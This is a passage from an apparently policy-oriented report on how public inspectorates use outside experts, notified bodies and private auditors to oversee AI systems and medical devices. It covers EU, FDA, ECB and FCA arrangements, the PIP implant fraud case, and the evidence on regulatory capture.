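The answer for the credit model changes if a large bank also uses it to calculate how much capital the bank must hold, because the bank's failure would hurt many people who never dealt with it. The answer for the frontier developer also varies by task. Stein and colleagues would leave its management procedures, most of its security and its scores on standard question sets to private auditors under public oversight, because auditors already have mature methods for these.

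The evidence for the rule is limited. Stein and colleagues derived it from nine cases, nearly all American, in which public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when the audit was more critical. They did not measure whether those audits caught more faults. The rule therefore describes how existing regulators divide the work, on the assumption that these arrangements suit the conditions. Some of the measures are also crude. For example, they rated the uncertainty of an industry's risks partly by the number of pages in its technical standards.

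They also leave out audits of products, which are a device inspectorate's daily work. A program that reads X-rays can do serious harm, which is a reason for the regulator to audit it, but there are more than a thousand such devices, which is a reason to use private auditors. The EU chose private notified bodies and the FDA chose its own reviewers, so the rule does not settle who should do the audits. It also gives little guidance for a regulator that lacks the staff to judge an auditor's work.

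### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the evidence

Regulators use outside experts in at least seven ways. An expert whom the inspected firm chooses and pays can still be useful, but the regulator has to check more of the work.

| Form | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who sees the firm's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | Up to three members per task |
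| FDA advisory committee | The FDA | The FDA | Usually nobody, since it discusses topics in public |
| Expert for one model evaluation | The Commission, though the developer can object | The Commission | The expert, with up to the same access as the developer's staff |
| Pool for data protection authorities | The EDPB, for each project | The EDPB | The expert, under an authority's direction |
| Consultant on an ECB mission | The ECB | The ECB, out of fees from banks | The consultant, as part of the mission |
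| UK skilled-person review | Usually the firm, with the regulator's approval | The firm | The skilled person |
| Audit that the firm commissions | The firm | The firm | The auditor, while the regulator may see only a report |

### Advisory panels

The AI Act gives the AI Office a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission named the panel's 60 members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members and reserves at least four fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. On the Commission's published list, 11 members come from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel therefore gives the AI Office access to people whom the office's citizenship rule for staff would normally keep it from hiring.

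Members serve for two years, and most keep working at universities. They advise on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, and can send the Office a formal warning about a dangerous one if at least 31 of them vote for it. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. If these three need a developer's documents, 20 members have to back the request and the Office has to agree. Only the three can see the documents, for a limited time.

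These limits protect trade secrets, but they make the panel depend on the body it advises. The Commission also pays members only for tasks the AI Office requested, so preparing a warning on their own initiative is unpaid. The panel can still respond to events, as it did on 9 October 2026, when it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

National market surveillance authorities can also ask the panel for help. Each request the AI Office accepts takes up three members, so 20 at once would take up the whole panel. The fields the Commission lists for members include testing what models can do, cyberattacks, developers' security and measuring computing power. The list doesn't mention medicine or lending, so an authority examining an X-ray program will probably have to look elsewhere.

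The lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, works within the Office and can take part in its daily work. According to the University of Oxford, the role covers the scientific assessment of general-purpose models as well as testing and evaluation. The Commission's list of panel members still included Abate in November 2026. The rules require members to be independent of AI companies but do not mention independence from the Commission, so he may well be allowed to hold both roles. But a panel member who helped produce the Office's scientific work is badly placed to check it.

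The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee is smaller, with nine core voting members selected by the FDA commissioner or a delegate. Temporary members join for particular topics. The committee first met in November 2024. A year later it discussed devices that use generative AI for mental health, including what evidence firms should provide before sale and how they should monitor the devices afterwards. The committee's charter does not require the FDA to convene it every year. According to the notice of the second meeting, FDA's *November 6, 2025* (2025), such committees' recommendations do not bind the agency, though it generally follows them.

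A committee like this helps an agency decide what to require of a whole class of devices, but it cannot help a reviewer whose file is due next month. Its public meetings let outsiders hear the advice, but they would discourage a firm from sharing confidential test results. Members disclose their finances on a form, which the FDA checks for conflicts of interest. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) found that the FDA should be more open about its policies for deciding what counts as a conflict of interest.

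### Experts for a single case

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs how the AI Office brings in outsiders to test a particular model. It took effect as the Office gained its enforcement powers. The Commission can appoint a panel member directly, choose from a standing list, or run a procurement procedure. The expert may get access to the model's parameters, its source code and the servers that run it, up to the level the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Smaller regulators have to negotiate for these terms.

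To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management and staff, and at contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph described the pool of independent evaluators able to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. Many of these evaluators presumably gained their experience working for developers, so a strict check will exclude some of the most capable. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but does not make every contract disqualifying.

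The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. This high bar makes it hard for a developer to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

Data protection authorities draw experts from a common pool. The EDPB's *Support Pool of Experts (SPE) Programme* reports that more than 900 people applied to the first list and more than 600 got onto it, but only 20 have worked on projects. The programme started 22 projects from July 2022 until about the end of 2025, roughly six a year against an aim of about ten. A long list does not guarantee much use, and each project needs someone to write its terms of reference, get the participating authorities' comments and contact the best-qualified candidates in turn. A small authority may not have the staff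 time for this.

Getting onto the list shows little about a person's ability. Applicants need a degree, normally three years of relevant experience and 12 months in their chosen field during the last five years, and they rate their own competence. The main selection happens when the EDPB ranks candidates for a project. Those selected can then help with evidence and take part in inspections under the national authority's direction.

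All but one of the projects involved several authorities. The public results include reports on auditing AI and on the privacy risks of large language models, and a free program for checking websites by Jérôme Gorin, one of the experts. The EDPB cannot disclose every project because some concern enforcement. On the public evidence, though, the pool has been more useful for developing shared methods than for providing extra staff on individual cases.

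### Consultants on supervisory missions

Bank supervisors use far more outside help. The ECB spent €37.1 million on consultants for its core supervisory tasks in 2025, about 5% of what its supervision cost. That was €5 million less than in 2024, partly because it needed fewer consultants for on-site inspections. It uses them for specialised skills and during busy periods.

Some of these consultants join ECB missions to inspect banks on site or investigate the models banks use to calculate their capital. The ECB's *Expert assessments for on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2026) sets a ceiling of €106 million for contracts that run for three years and extend automatically for a fourth unless the ECB decides otherwise. Quality counted for 60% of each bid's score and price for 40%. For missions on credit risk, 16 bidders applied and 12 won a place.

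As a rule, the ECB offers work to the winners in order of their ranking. This speeds up hiring because it does not have to hold a new competition for each mission, and a long ranking should help when the first choice has a conflict of interest. The ECB will need those alternatives, because the 12 winners include Deloitte, PwC and KPMG, which also audit and advise banks. Seven of the 12 also said they would use subcontractors, so checking only the winning firm for conflicts could miss those of the person who reads the bank's files.

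The main strength of this arrangement is that the consultant works inside a mission that the ECB leads. If the bank's answer to a question seems evasive, the head of the mission can change the plan the next morning, something a supervisor cannot do after receiving a finished report three months later.

### Skilled-person reviews

British financial regulators can instead order a review by a "skilled person", an outside firm that examines whatever part of a business worries them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets, ordered 31 such reviews in the year to March 2026. It set the scope of each review, and the inspected firms paid. The FCA chose the reviewer in five cases and the inspected firm chose in the other 26. When the inspected firm chooses, it proposes a reviewer for the FCA to approve, according to the FCA's *Skilled person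 reviews*. The FCA ordered eight more reviews between April and June 2026, and the inspected firms chose the reviewer in all of them.

The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. That total is nearly three times the annual budget of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. Costs varied widely. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) puts the cost of one review of an insurance intermediary at about £258,000 and the combined cost of two reviews of insurers at about £367,000. The other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million.

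A power to make firms pay for outside reviews will appeal to an inspectorate with no money for specialists, but its staff still have to write the scope, approve the reviewer and read the report. The firm pays whether or not the review finds anything, which is a reason to use the power sparingly. The FCA's record also offers little evidence on machine learning, since only one of the 31 reviews was about technology and information management, while 12 were about financial crime.

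### Audits that the firm commissions

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required this. In the EU, developers that follow the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models can use external evaluations as part of showing that they comply. The European Commission has been consulting experts on how independent and how qualified these evaluators must be.

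Such audits cost the regulator almost nothing and can cover every developer every year. By the rule above, they suit work that has standard methods. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety procedure much as auditors check quality systems in other industries. But two competent auditors testing whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack might choose different tests and reach different answers, so the developer can pick the auditor whose tests it expects to pass.

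Regulators can limit this. Stein and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and setting quality standards, with consequences for auditors that fail to meet them. A regulator could also require a say in the choice of auditor, as the FCA has, demand the full report on the day the developer receives it, and repeat part of one audit in ten. It could repeat little of that work without the power to see the auditor's working papers.

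### What the contract should cover

Conflict checks should cover the individuals who will do the work, their employer and any subcontractors. They should also address conflicts that could arise after the work ends. The Commission's rules for model evaluations require its experts to stay independent only during the appointment. The rules are stricter for a developer's outside experts who see confidential files in a fining case. These experts must report taking a job with that developer or a rival within three years of the investigation. An inspectorate can put a similar duty in its own contracts, so that it at least learns when a former expert joins a firm they tested.

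Confidentiality terms usually protect the firm's secrets, but the inspectorate has secrets too. An expert who has seen its test scans could later advise a manufacturer on how to pass the test. The contract should therefore specify where the expert may store the files, who else may open them and when the expert must delete them. The simplest precaution is to have the expert work on the inspectorate's computers.

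Ownership of the results matters most when a firm challenges a finding in court. Under the EDPB's terms, everything the expert produces, including the copyright, belongs to the authority that signed the contract, at no extra charge. An inspectorate should specify that this covers the test plan, the code, the raw results and the failed runs. A consultancy that uses its own software may refuse to give it up. The inspectorate can then settle for the right to rerun the software and to show a court how it works. If the consultancy refuses that too, the inspectorate should find another one.

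When an outside expert leaves, the inspectorate loses what they learned unless the contract requires them to pass it on. Stein and colleagues point out that private parties with inside access often learn the most but do not always share it, as with oil companies' research on climate change. A good handover clause requires an in-house engineer to repeat the test from the expert's written instructions, and makes the last fifth of the fee due only when the repeat succeeds. The contract should also require the expert to defend the findings at a hearing, which may take place two years after the last invoice.

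### When nobody can judge the report

An outside report can be correct and still mislead the people who ordered it. Suppose a consultant tests a credit model on 10,000 loans. The model predicted 300 defaults, and 330 occurred. The consultant concludes that this is consistent with the forecast, because chance alone could move the count by about 33 if borrowers default independently. The inspector, who has no training in statistics, copies the conclusion into the file and closes the case.

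An engineer or statistician on the staff would have asked for the results by year.

| Loans | Number | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three years | 8,000 | 240 | 240 |
| Latest year | 2,000 | 60 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 330 |

In the latest year, the count differed from the model's forecast by 30, when chance would rarely account for a difference of more than about 15. Either the model or the economy has got worse, and a lending specialist would have to find out which. The consultant's arithmetic was correct, but the contract called only for a check of the forecast's accuracy, and nobody in the inspectorate knew enough to ask whether the forecast was still accurate.

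An inspectorate is easy to overrule if its staff cannot follow its experts' reports. If a bank's lawyers produce a consultant who disagrees with the inspectorate's, an inspector who cannot follow either of them has no basis for a decision. Managers can check for this problem by counting how many expert reports the staff sent back with questions or corrections. If they sent back none out of 20, the experts may all be excellent, but more likely nobody read the reports closely.

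For each kind of work it contracts out, an inspectorate needs someone who can write the test plan, rerun part of the test and explain the result to a lawyer. This person can know less than the expert. A competent engineer who has never trained a frontier model can still check whether an evaluator recorded the failed runs and whether the conclusion holds with different test questions. Engineers cannot check clinical judgements, but if a dermatologist has labelled photographs for a test, the inspectorate can ask a second dermatologist to label 50 of them without seeing the first one's answers.

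Overseeing outside firms takes fewer staff than running every test in house, but it still requires some. In the staffing example, engineers spent 8,400 hours a year on 120 inspections. If outside firms ran every test and staff spent 15 hours on each to specify it, repeat part of it and question the report, the inspectorate would need 1,800 hours, or one and a half engineers. Two is a sensible minimum, so that the work can continue if one leaves.

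Inspectorates can leave testing to private auditors for products such as radio equipment, where the auditors can check each device against settled requirements. Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies first learned through continued access to firms' information, then wrote more standardized guidelines, and only later left some of the auditing to private firms. An inspectorate new to machine learning can follow the same order by running its first tests of each kind itself, with an outside expert's help if necessary, and contracting out later ones.

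## Checking the competence of notified bodies

The EU leaves the testing of many products to notified bodies, so its public inspectorates have to judge whether those bodies are competent. The maker of the X-ray program, for example, chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment. A national office called the notifying authority designates the notified body and monitors it afterwards. Hospitals may start using the program before any public official has looked at it, so patients depend on the notifying authority's ability to tell a good assessor from a poor one.

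Notified bodies assess only some of the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. As Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, developers of programs for schools, employers and lenders assess their own systems. Outside assessment is for products that already needed it, such as many medical devices, and for biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their faces, voices or behaviour. A biometric developer may also assess itself if it fully applies harmonised standards, most of which are still missing. The market surveillance authority is the only outside check on a credit model under the Act.

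### How a notified body missed the PIP fraud

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file. Hundreds of thousands of women received them. TÜV Rheinland visited the firm eight times between 1998 and 2008 but did not examine the implants or the business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff hid the evidence before visits, which the auditors announced about ten days ahead. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

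Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take every necessary step once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left damages to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In another case in 2020, the same German court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. French courts disagreed with one another for years. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent and held it liable to many of the women who had sued. The company has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

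Auditors could have caught this fraud by comparing purchases with output. A firm that sells 100,000 implants of 300 grams each needs 30 tonnes of gel, so invoices for only eight tonnes would have led auditors to ask what the rest of the implants contained. A machine learning developer leaves similar traces. If it says it trained its model on scans from 12 hospitals, it should have 12 data agreements and records of 12 transfers.

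In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least every three years. The 2017 medical device regulation made these visits compulsory, but required them only every five years. For the riskiest devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material match the number of finished products.

In 2013 the EU also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other countries examine a notified body together with its own national authority. Before then, one national authority could designate a poor assessor whose certificates were valid throughout the EU. The number of notified bodies for devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 by 2017, partly because firms merged or left the business, so the fall does not measure how many weak assessors the joint teams found.

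A surprise visit to a software firm may reveal little more than desks and laptops, but it is still useful if the auditor asks for the fingerprint of the model customers are using that day and compares it with that of the certified version.

### From application to monitoring

Designation under the AI Act has five steps.

1. The assessor applies to the notifying authority in its own country and lists the kinds of assessment and types of AI system it wants to cover.
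2. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise it sends documents to prove that it meets each requirement, including skilled staff, independence, cybersecurity and liability insurance. It may not design, sell or advise on the systems it assesses.
3. The notifying authority examines this evidence, or the state gives the task to its national accreditation body.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the assessor is accredited and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, it can start work.
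5. The authority monitors the notified body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a notified body's competence.

Accreditation is a formal statement that an assessor meets a technical standard. Each EU country has one accreditation body, which is not allowed to make a profit, so accreditors do not compete for customers by being lenient. In the Netherlands, the Accreditation Council checks every year whether the organisations it has accredited are competent, consistent and impartial, according to the Algorithm Register's *Accreditation Council*.

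| | AI Act designation | Medical device designation | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the assessor | The national authority or accreditation body | The national authority with a joint team | The national accreditation body |
| What staff must show | Experience and knowledge of AI, data and the Act's requirements | Set degrees and years of experience for each role | Competence under standards such as ISO/IEC 17065, for product certifiers |
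| Check from other countries | Two weeks or two months to object | The joint team's opinion, then 28 days to object | Accreditors review one another |
| Later checks | Regular monitoring | Yearly checks, and a full reassessment with a joint team every few years | Regular surveillance |

The AI Act's procedure has no joint assessment team. Another country has two weeks to object, and it would have to base its objection on a certificate and a description rather than on the assessor's work. The procedure's quality therefore depends heavily on one national authority or accreditor.

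The 2026 amendments could bring back joint teams for device assessors. They let an organisation file one application and go through one assessment under both the AI Act and the law on its products, but only if the product law provides for this. In a position paper written before the EU adopted the amendments, BSI (2026), a large British certification company with a notified body in the Netherlands, pointed out that the medical device regulation did not do so.

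### What a notified body must show about machine learning

The European Union's amending regulation added a list of codes that define what an assessor may examine, with one set for products and another for technologies. To assess the X-ray program, an assessor needs the code for medical devices and the code for systems that process images and video. If the manufacturer adds a function that drafts the radiologist's report, the assessor also needs the code for generative AI. Without that code, it should not certify the new version, even if it has examined every earlier one.

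The codes define what a notified body may assess but set no level of skill. The Act requires the body to have enough permanently available people who know the relevant systems and data, and enough in-house skill to judge work it contracts out. The device regulation is more specific. For example, it requires a product reviewer to have a relevant degree and four years of professional experience. The Commission has planned guidelines on competences and designation, according to a document on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments.

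BSI's paper lists the subjects that device assessors have not had to master under their existing designations: testing data sets, bias, logs, human oversight and monitoring over a system's life. It also stresses that the notified body must sometimes run tests itself. An authority can turn these points into practical demands on notified bodies.

| Ability | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
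| Checking data | A reviewer's degree in data science | The reviewer finds the patients who appear in both of two image sets |
| Judging test results | A procedure that calls for a statistician | The statistician's notes on a completed file with a small subgroup |
| Running a test | A contract with a laboratory | The notified body's staff reproduce a manufacturer's figure on their own equipment |
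| Judging a change | A form for classifying changes | Two reviewers independently give the same answer on ten real changes |

Requiring a long list of qualifications has drawbacks. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that notified bodies would need extensive staff if the requirements became unnecessarily detailed. A rule that every reviewer must have five years' experience in medical AI would also exclude an engineer who had spent ten years finding faults in credit models. That engineer could qualify through the practical tests in the table.

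### Testing the assessor

Staff files can show whether qualified people did the work. Suppose a notified body issued 60 certificates for machine learning devices last year and employs two engineers. At 1,200 hours each, they had 40 hours per certificate. If the body's procedures allow 80 hours for the technical review, either other people did half the work or it was left undone. The authority can pick ten certificates, see who signed the review of the data, and check when the notified body authorised that person to do such reviews.

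In a witnessed audit, an official accompanies the notified body's auditors to a manufacturer and watches without taking part. The authority should choose the manufacturer, because the notified body would probably offer its best auditor and most orderly client. The official can note whether the auditors ask how many times the firm ran the final test, and whether they accept "once" without asking for the log. Auditors try harder when watched, so a poor witnessed audit is strong evidence against a notified body, while a good one is only weak evidence in its favour.

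Re-examining completed assessments takes longer but gives better evidence. The AI Act obliges notified bodies to hand over their documentation on request, including what the manufacturer gave them. The authority could draw 20 of the 60 files at random and have an engineer repeat the main checks. If three of the 20 files contain a major fault that the reviewers missed, the rate is 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 5% to 36%. That result would justify demanding an explanation and a larger sample, but it is too imprecise to rank notified bodies.

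The authority can compare notified bodies by giving them all the same mock file with planted faults. In 2014 the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten tried something similar. She approached notified bodies with a file for a surgical mesh that was really the netting from a bag of mandarins, and several responded favourably. An authority would learn most by not announcing such a test.

This work takes specialists. Re-examining 20 files a year from each of four notified bodies, at 40 hours a file, takes 3,200 hours, or the work of nearly three full-time engineers. A country with one notified body needs only two thirds of a full-time engineer, and a part-time post is hard to fill. Joint teams would help, because three such countries could share two engineers and examine one another's assessors.

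### How many notified bodies there are

*Article 35* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of designated notified bodies and keep it up to date. In December 2026 the number designated under the Act was probably zero or close to it. After the political deal on the amendments, Team-NB wrote that designation could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. Many countries had also been late to name the responsible authorities.

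Two companies have gained accreditation, the step before designation. DEKRA (2026), a German inspection group, announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first organisation accredited for biometric systems under the Act. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council, also for biometric systems. Neither announcement mentions designation by a state, and neither accreditation covers medical devices. Accreditation at this stage can show that a company has suitable staff and procedures, but not how well it carries out assessments under rules that do not yet apply.

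Many device assessors may never apply. RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2025) reports that Koen Cobbaert, a manager at Philips, told a conference that, according to Team-NB, only 20 of its 44 members (45%) were interested. That figure measures interest in spring 2025, not applications. A manufacturer whose notified body does not apply would have to move to another one. Some of the other 24 members may certify few devices with machine learning, so the loss could be smaller than the figure suggests.

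Even notified bodies that want to take part have trouble hiring. BSI has been recruiting AI experts as technical reviewers since March 2021, and Sarah Mathew, who leads its work on AI regulation, told the conference that data scientists were scarce and very expensive. Its competitor TÜV SÜD hires software and AI specialists and teaches them about medical devices.

Notified bodies may have little time to assess products before the AI Act's rules apply. Under the device regulation, assessors could apply for designation from November 2017, and the first was designated in January 2019, 14 months later. If the AI Act's procedure opens in February 2027 and moves at the same pace, the first designations would come in April 2028, four months before the rules for products apply. The FDA had authorised 1,450 devices by June 2026. If that many devices each needed 80 hours of a specialist's time, the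 work would take 116,000 hours, or about 97 people's casework for a year. Notified bodies would need 64 specialists to finish it in 18 months, or 290 to finish it in four. The real workload will be smaller at first, because the rules exempt devices already on sale until their design changes significantly.

As a stopgap, the amendments let device assessors examine AI products before they have a designation under the AI Act, if their existing designation covered independence, impartiality, integrity and competent staff. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. BSI doubted that the condition on staff made sense, because authorities had examined those staff as device reviewers before the AI Act existed. According to the regulation's recitals, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules take effect. An organisation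 that applied on the last day and waited 14 months would get its designation in March 2029.

### The dispute over data set checks

The Commission's proposed amendments left out several references in the article on assessing products such as medical devices. These references extended the notified bodies' powers over data, tests and models to such products. They also required the manufacturer to retrain the system before applying again if the training data failed the assessment.

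BSI argued that, without these references, notified bodies would no longer be allowed to review or test data sets for such products, and that bias and gaps in the data could go undetected. In the case of the X-ray program, a notified body would still have read that the program was correct on 915 of 1,000 test scans, but it would have had no clear right to open the data and discover that some patients appeared in both the training and test sets.

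BSI also sells testing of algorithms and data sets, so it had a commercial interest in making this argument. That does not weaken the argument, because a reader of a test report cannot find duplicated patients without seeing the data.

The EU kept the checks, and the final text restores every reference that BSI wanted. It also requires notified bodies to assess the manufacturer's quality management system under the Act.

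The case for lighter procedures is stronger for designation than for data. Team-NB argues that device assessors already certify products that use AI, and that national authorities already supervise them. A second full examination would repeat much of the first, raise costs and delay new devices. Delay can also harm patients, for example if a hospital has to wait a year for a program that finds collapsed lungs sooner. BSI proposed treating the new designation as an extension of the old one, with the authority checking only AI-specific skills. This division is sensible because an assessor's legal status and insurance do not depend on the technology it examines, whereas its staff's ability to find faults in a data set does. A device assessor with years of experience in AI should be able to demonstrate that ability easily from its past files.

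The law may change again. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit particular AI Act requirements for those products. The EU is also reforming its medical device rules. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, largely keeping the Commission's proposal of December 2025. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies including TÜV Rheinland, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from those checks, but the warning is specific enough to test against the final text, which Parliament and the member states still have to agree on.

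### Who chooses the assessor

A notified body that refuses a certificate may lose a client, and the reforms after PIP did not change that. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for giving assessments to private organisations hired by the firms they assess. The Act tries to manage this conflict of interest with rules on independence but does not remove it.

Under the amendments, the Commission will entrust the assessment of a small group of systems to notified bodies. These are high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need outside assessment, such as some biometric systems built on a developer's own general-purpose model. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly. An assessor that wants more of this work therefore has to satisfy the Commission. BSI complained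 that the proposal did not explain how the Commission would choose between notified bodies, and a vague method could favour the largest.

For all other products the manufacturer chooses its notified body, and an authority can look for signs that this affects the body's decisions. A low refusal rate is not very informative, because manufacturers often withdraw an application before the notified body refuses it. It is more useful to ask which clients came from another notified body in the past two years and what that body had objected to. If five manufacturers moved after a dispute about test data and all five received certificates within months, the authority should re-examine those files first.

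A notified body that is paid to test a manufacturer's model and later certifies the product may be reluctant to find a fault that its own testers missed. The authority can ask which clients bought both services, and whether the reviewers who signed the certificate relied on their colleagues' results or repeated the tests.

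## Protecting inspectors from capture

A public inspector, unlike a notified body, has no clients to lose, but can still come to favour the firms under inspection. Economists use the term regulatory capture for a regulator serving the firms it oversees at the public's expense. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want. A few firms each gain a lot from a favourable rule and will spend money to obtain it, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to organise against it. If that were true of every regulator, teaching inspectors about machine learning would achieve little, because they would use their new skills to serve industry.

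Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), were less fatalistic about capture. They expect anyone who alleges it to say what the public interest required, to show that the regulator repeatedly moved away from it towards what industry wanted, and to show that industry deliberately brought this about. Passing a bad model because the file was too long does not meet that test, however much harm the model does. They also distinguish, in von Knebel's summary, between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which makes regulation clearly less useful than it could be, so a weakly captured regulator is still worth repairing.

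Firms can gain influence over an inspectorate without bribery, through its funding, its staff's hopes of a better job, its need for information from firms, an outlook that firms and inspectors share, and the checks it leaves to firms. Blocking one of these routes can strengthen another, so an agency has to consider all five together.

### Money

The FDA relies heavily on user fees from the firms it regulates. GAO puts these fees at $524 million in fiscal year 2008 and $3.3 billion in 2024, more than a fourfold rise after adjusting for inflation.

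| FDA funding | Share from user fees, 2008 | Share from user fees, latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 23% | 48% (2024) |
| Human drugs | 48% | 66% (2023) |
| Medical devices | 14% | 40% (2023) |

The FDA's 2027 budget request would take fees past half of the total, with $3.9 billion from fees and $3.3 billion from taxpayers (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

Every five years, the FDA negotiates with industry over what the agency will do in return for most of these fees. According to GAO, the FDA may agree, for example, to meet deadlines for reviewing applications or to publish guidance on topics that interest industry. The talks do not cover individual products, and Congress sets the standard of evidence a product has to meet. A firm pays when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides.

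Industry does gain a say in how staff spend their time. Missed FDA review deadlines are public, and firms will raise them at the next negotiation, but nobody negotiates a deadline for finding faults in products already on sale. The law adds to this imbalance for devices. It lets the FDA spend drug fees on monitoring the safety of medicines after sale, but it does not explicitly allow the same use of device fees, except for narrow tasks such as evaluating studies that the FDA required as a condition of approval. This matters more for a machine learning system than for a scalpel, because the system's performance can drift. The FDA may have fee money to review the X-ray program before clearance but no money to check it two years later.

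It is harder to establish whether fees make decisions worse. Von Knebel links drug fees to faster approvals and to more safety withdrawals afterwards. Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 studies on what influences FDA decisions besides clinical evidence, and two thirds of the studies measured quality by speed of approval (RAPS, 2026). Speed is a poor measure because a review can get faster when the agency hires more reviewers or when each reviewer takes less care.

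Fees can also make an agency more eager to review products. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt some radiology software, the category that includes the X-ray program, from 510(k) review. It argued that an exemption would not be in the public interest and that the law did not allow one. The FDA would also have lost the fees on those applications if it had granted the exemption.

A regulator funded by fees also depends more on each firm when fewer firms pay. Hundreds of firms make devices with machine learning, and none pays enough to pressure the FDA. If five developers of general-purpose models shared the cost of a supervisor equally, each would supply 20% of the supervisor's income, and any one of them could force a hiring freeze by contesting its bill.

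### Career prospects

Staff often leave a regulator for the industry it oversees. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reported on two doctors who tracked 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs and found that 26 left, 15 of whom later worked or consulted for drug companies. BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center* cites a 2018 count by the journal Science, in which 11 of 16 former FDA medical examiners worked for or advised companies they had recently regulated. These counts show that the move is common but do not measure how reviewers behaved before they left.

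Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Fed's research blog, described two views of how the prospect of industry jobs affects regulators. In the "quid pro quo" view, officials go easy on firms that might hire them. In the "regulatory schooling" view, ambitious officials have a reason to master and enforce the rules, because firms pay for people who know them thoroughly.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, examined the job moves of American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits the schooling view, since if regulators were trading leniency for jobs, exits should rise after lenient enforcement. Another, less flattering explanation is that banks in trouble with their regulator need people who know how it works, whether or not those people were strict.

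*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, who handled 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The study measures toughness by the damages collected, whether prosecutors also opened a criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of firm specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages.

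However, among the lawyers who joined specialist firms, those who were based in Washington or whose new firm employed many former SEC staff had weaker results on some measures. The researchers also could not see the cases that lawyers chose not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

At the FDA, how reviewers behave before leaving for industry seems to depend on their seniority. *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) links 724 drug reviewers to 1,121 applications from 2009 to 2019. About a fifth of the reviewers left for drug companies that had filed applications in that period. Of those who left, senior reviewers had approved drugs that later drew more reports of side effects, while junior reviewers had spent longer on their reviews. Yang interprets this as leniency by senior reviewers, who had the power to grant it, and extra effort by junior reviewers, who wanted to prove their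 ability. Both measures are imperfect, since a long review, for example, may just be a slow one.

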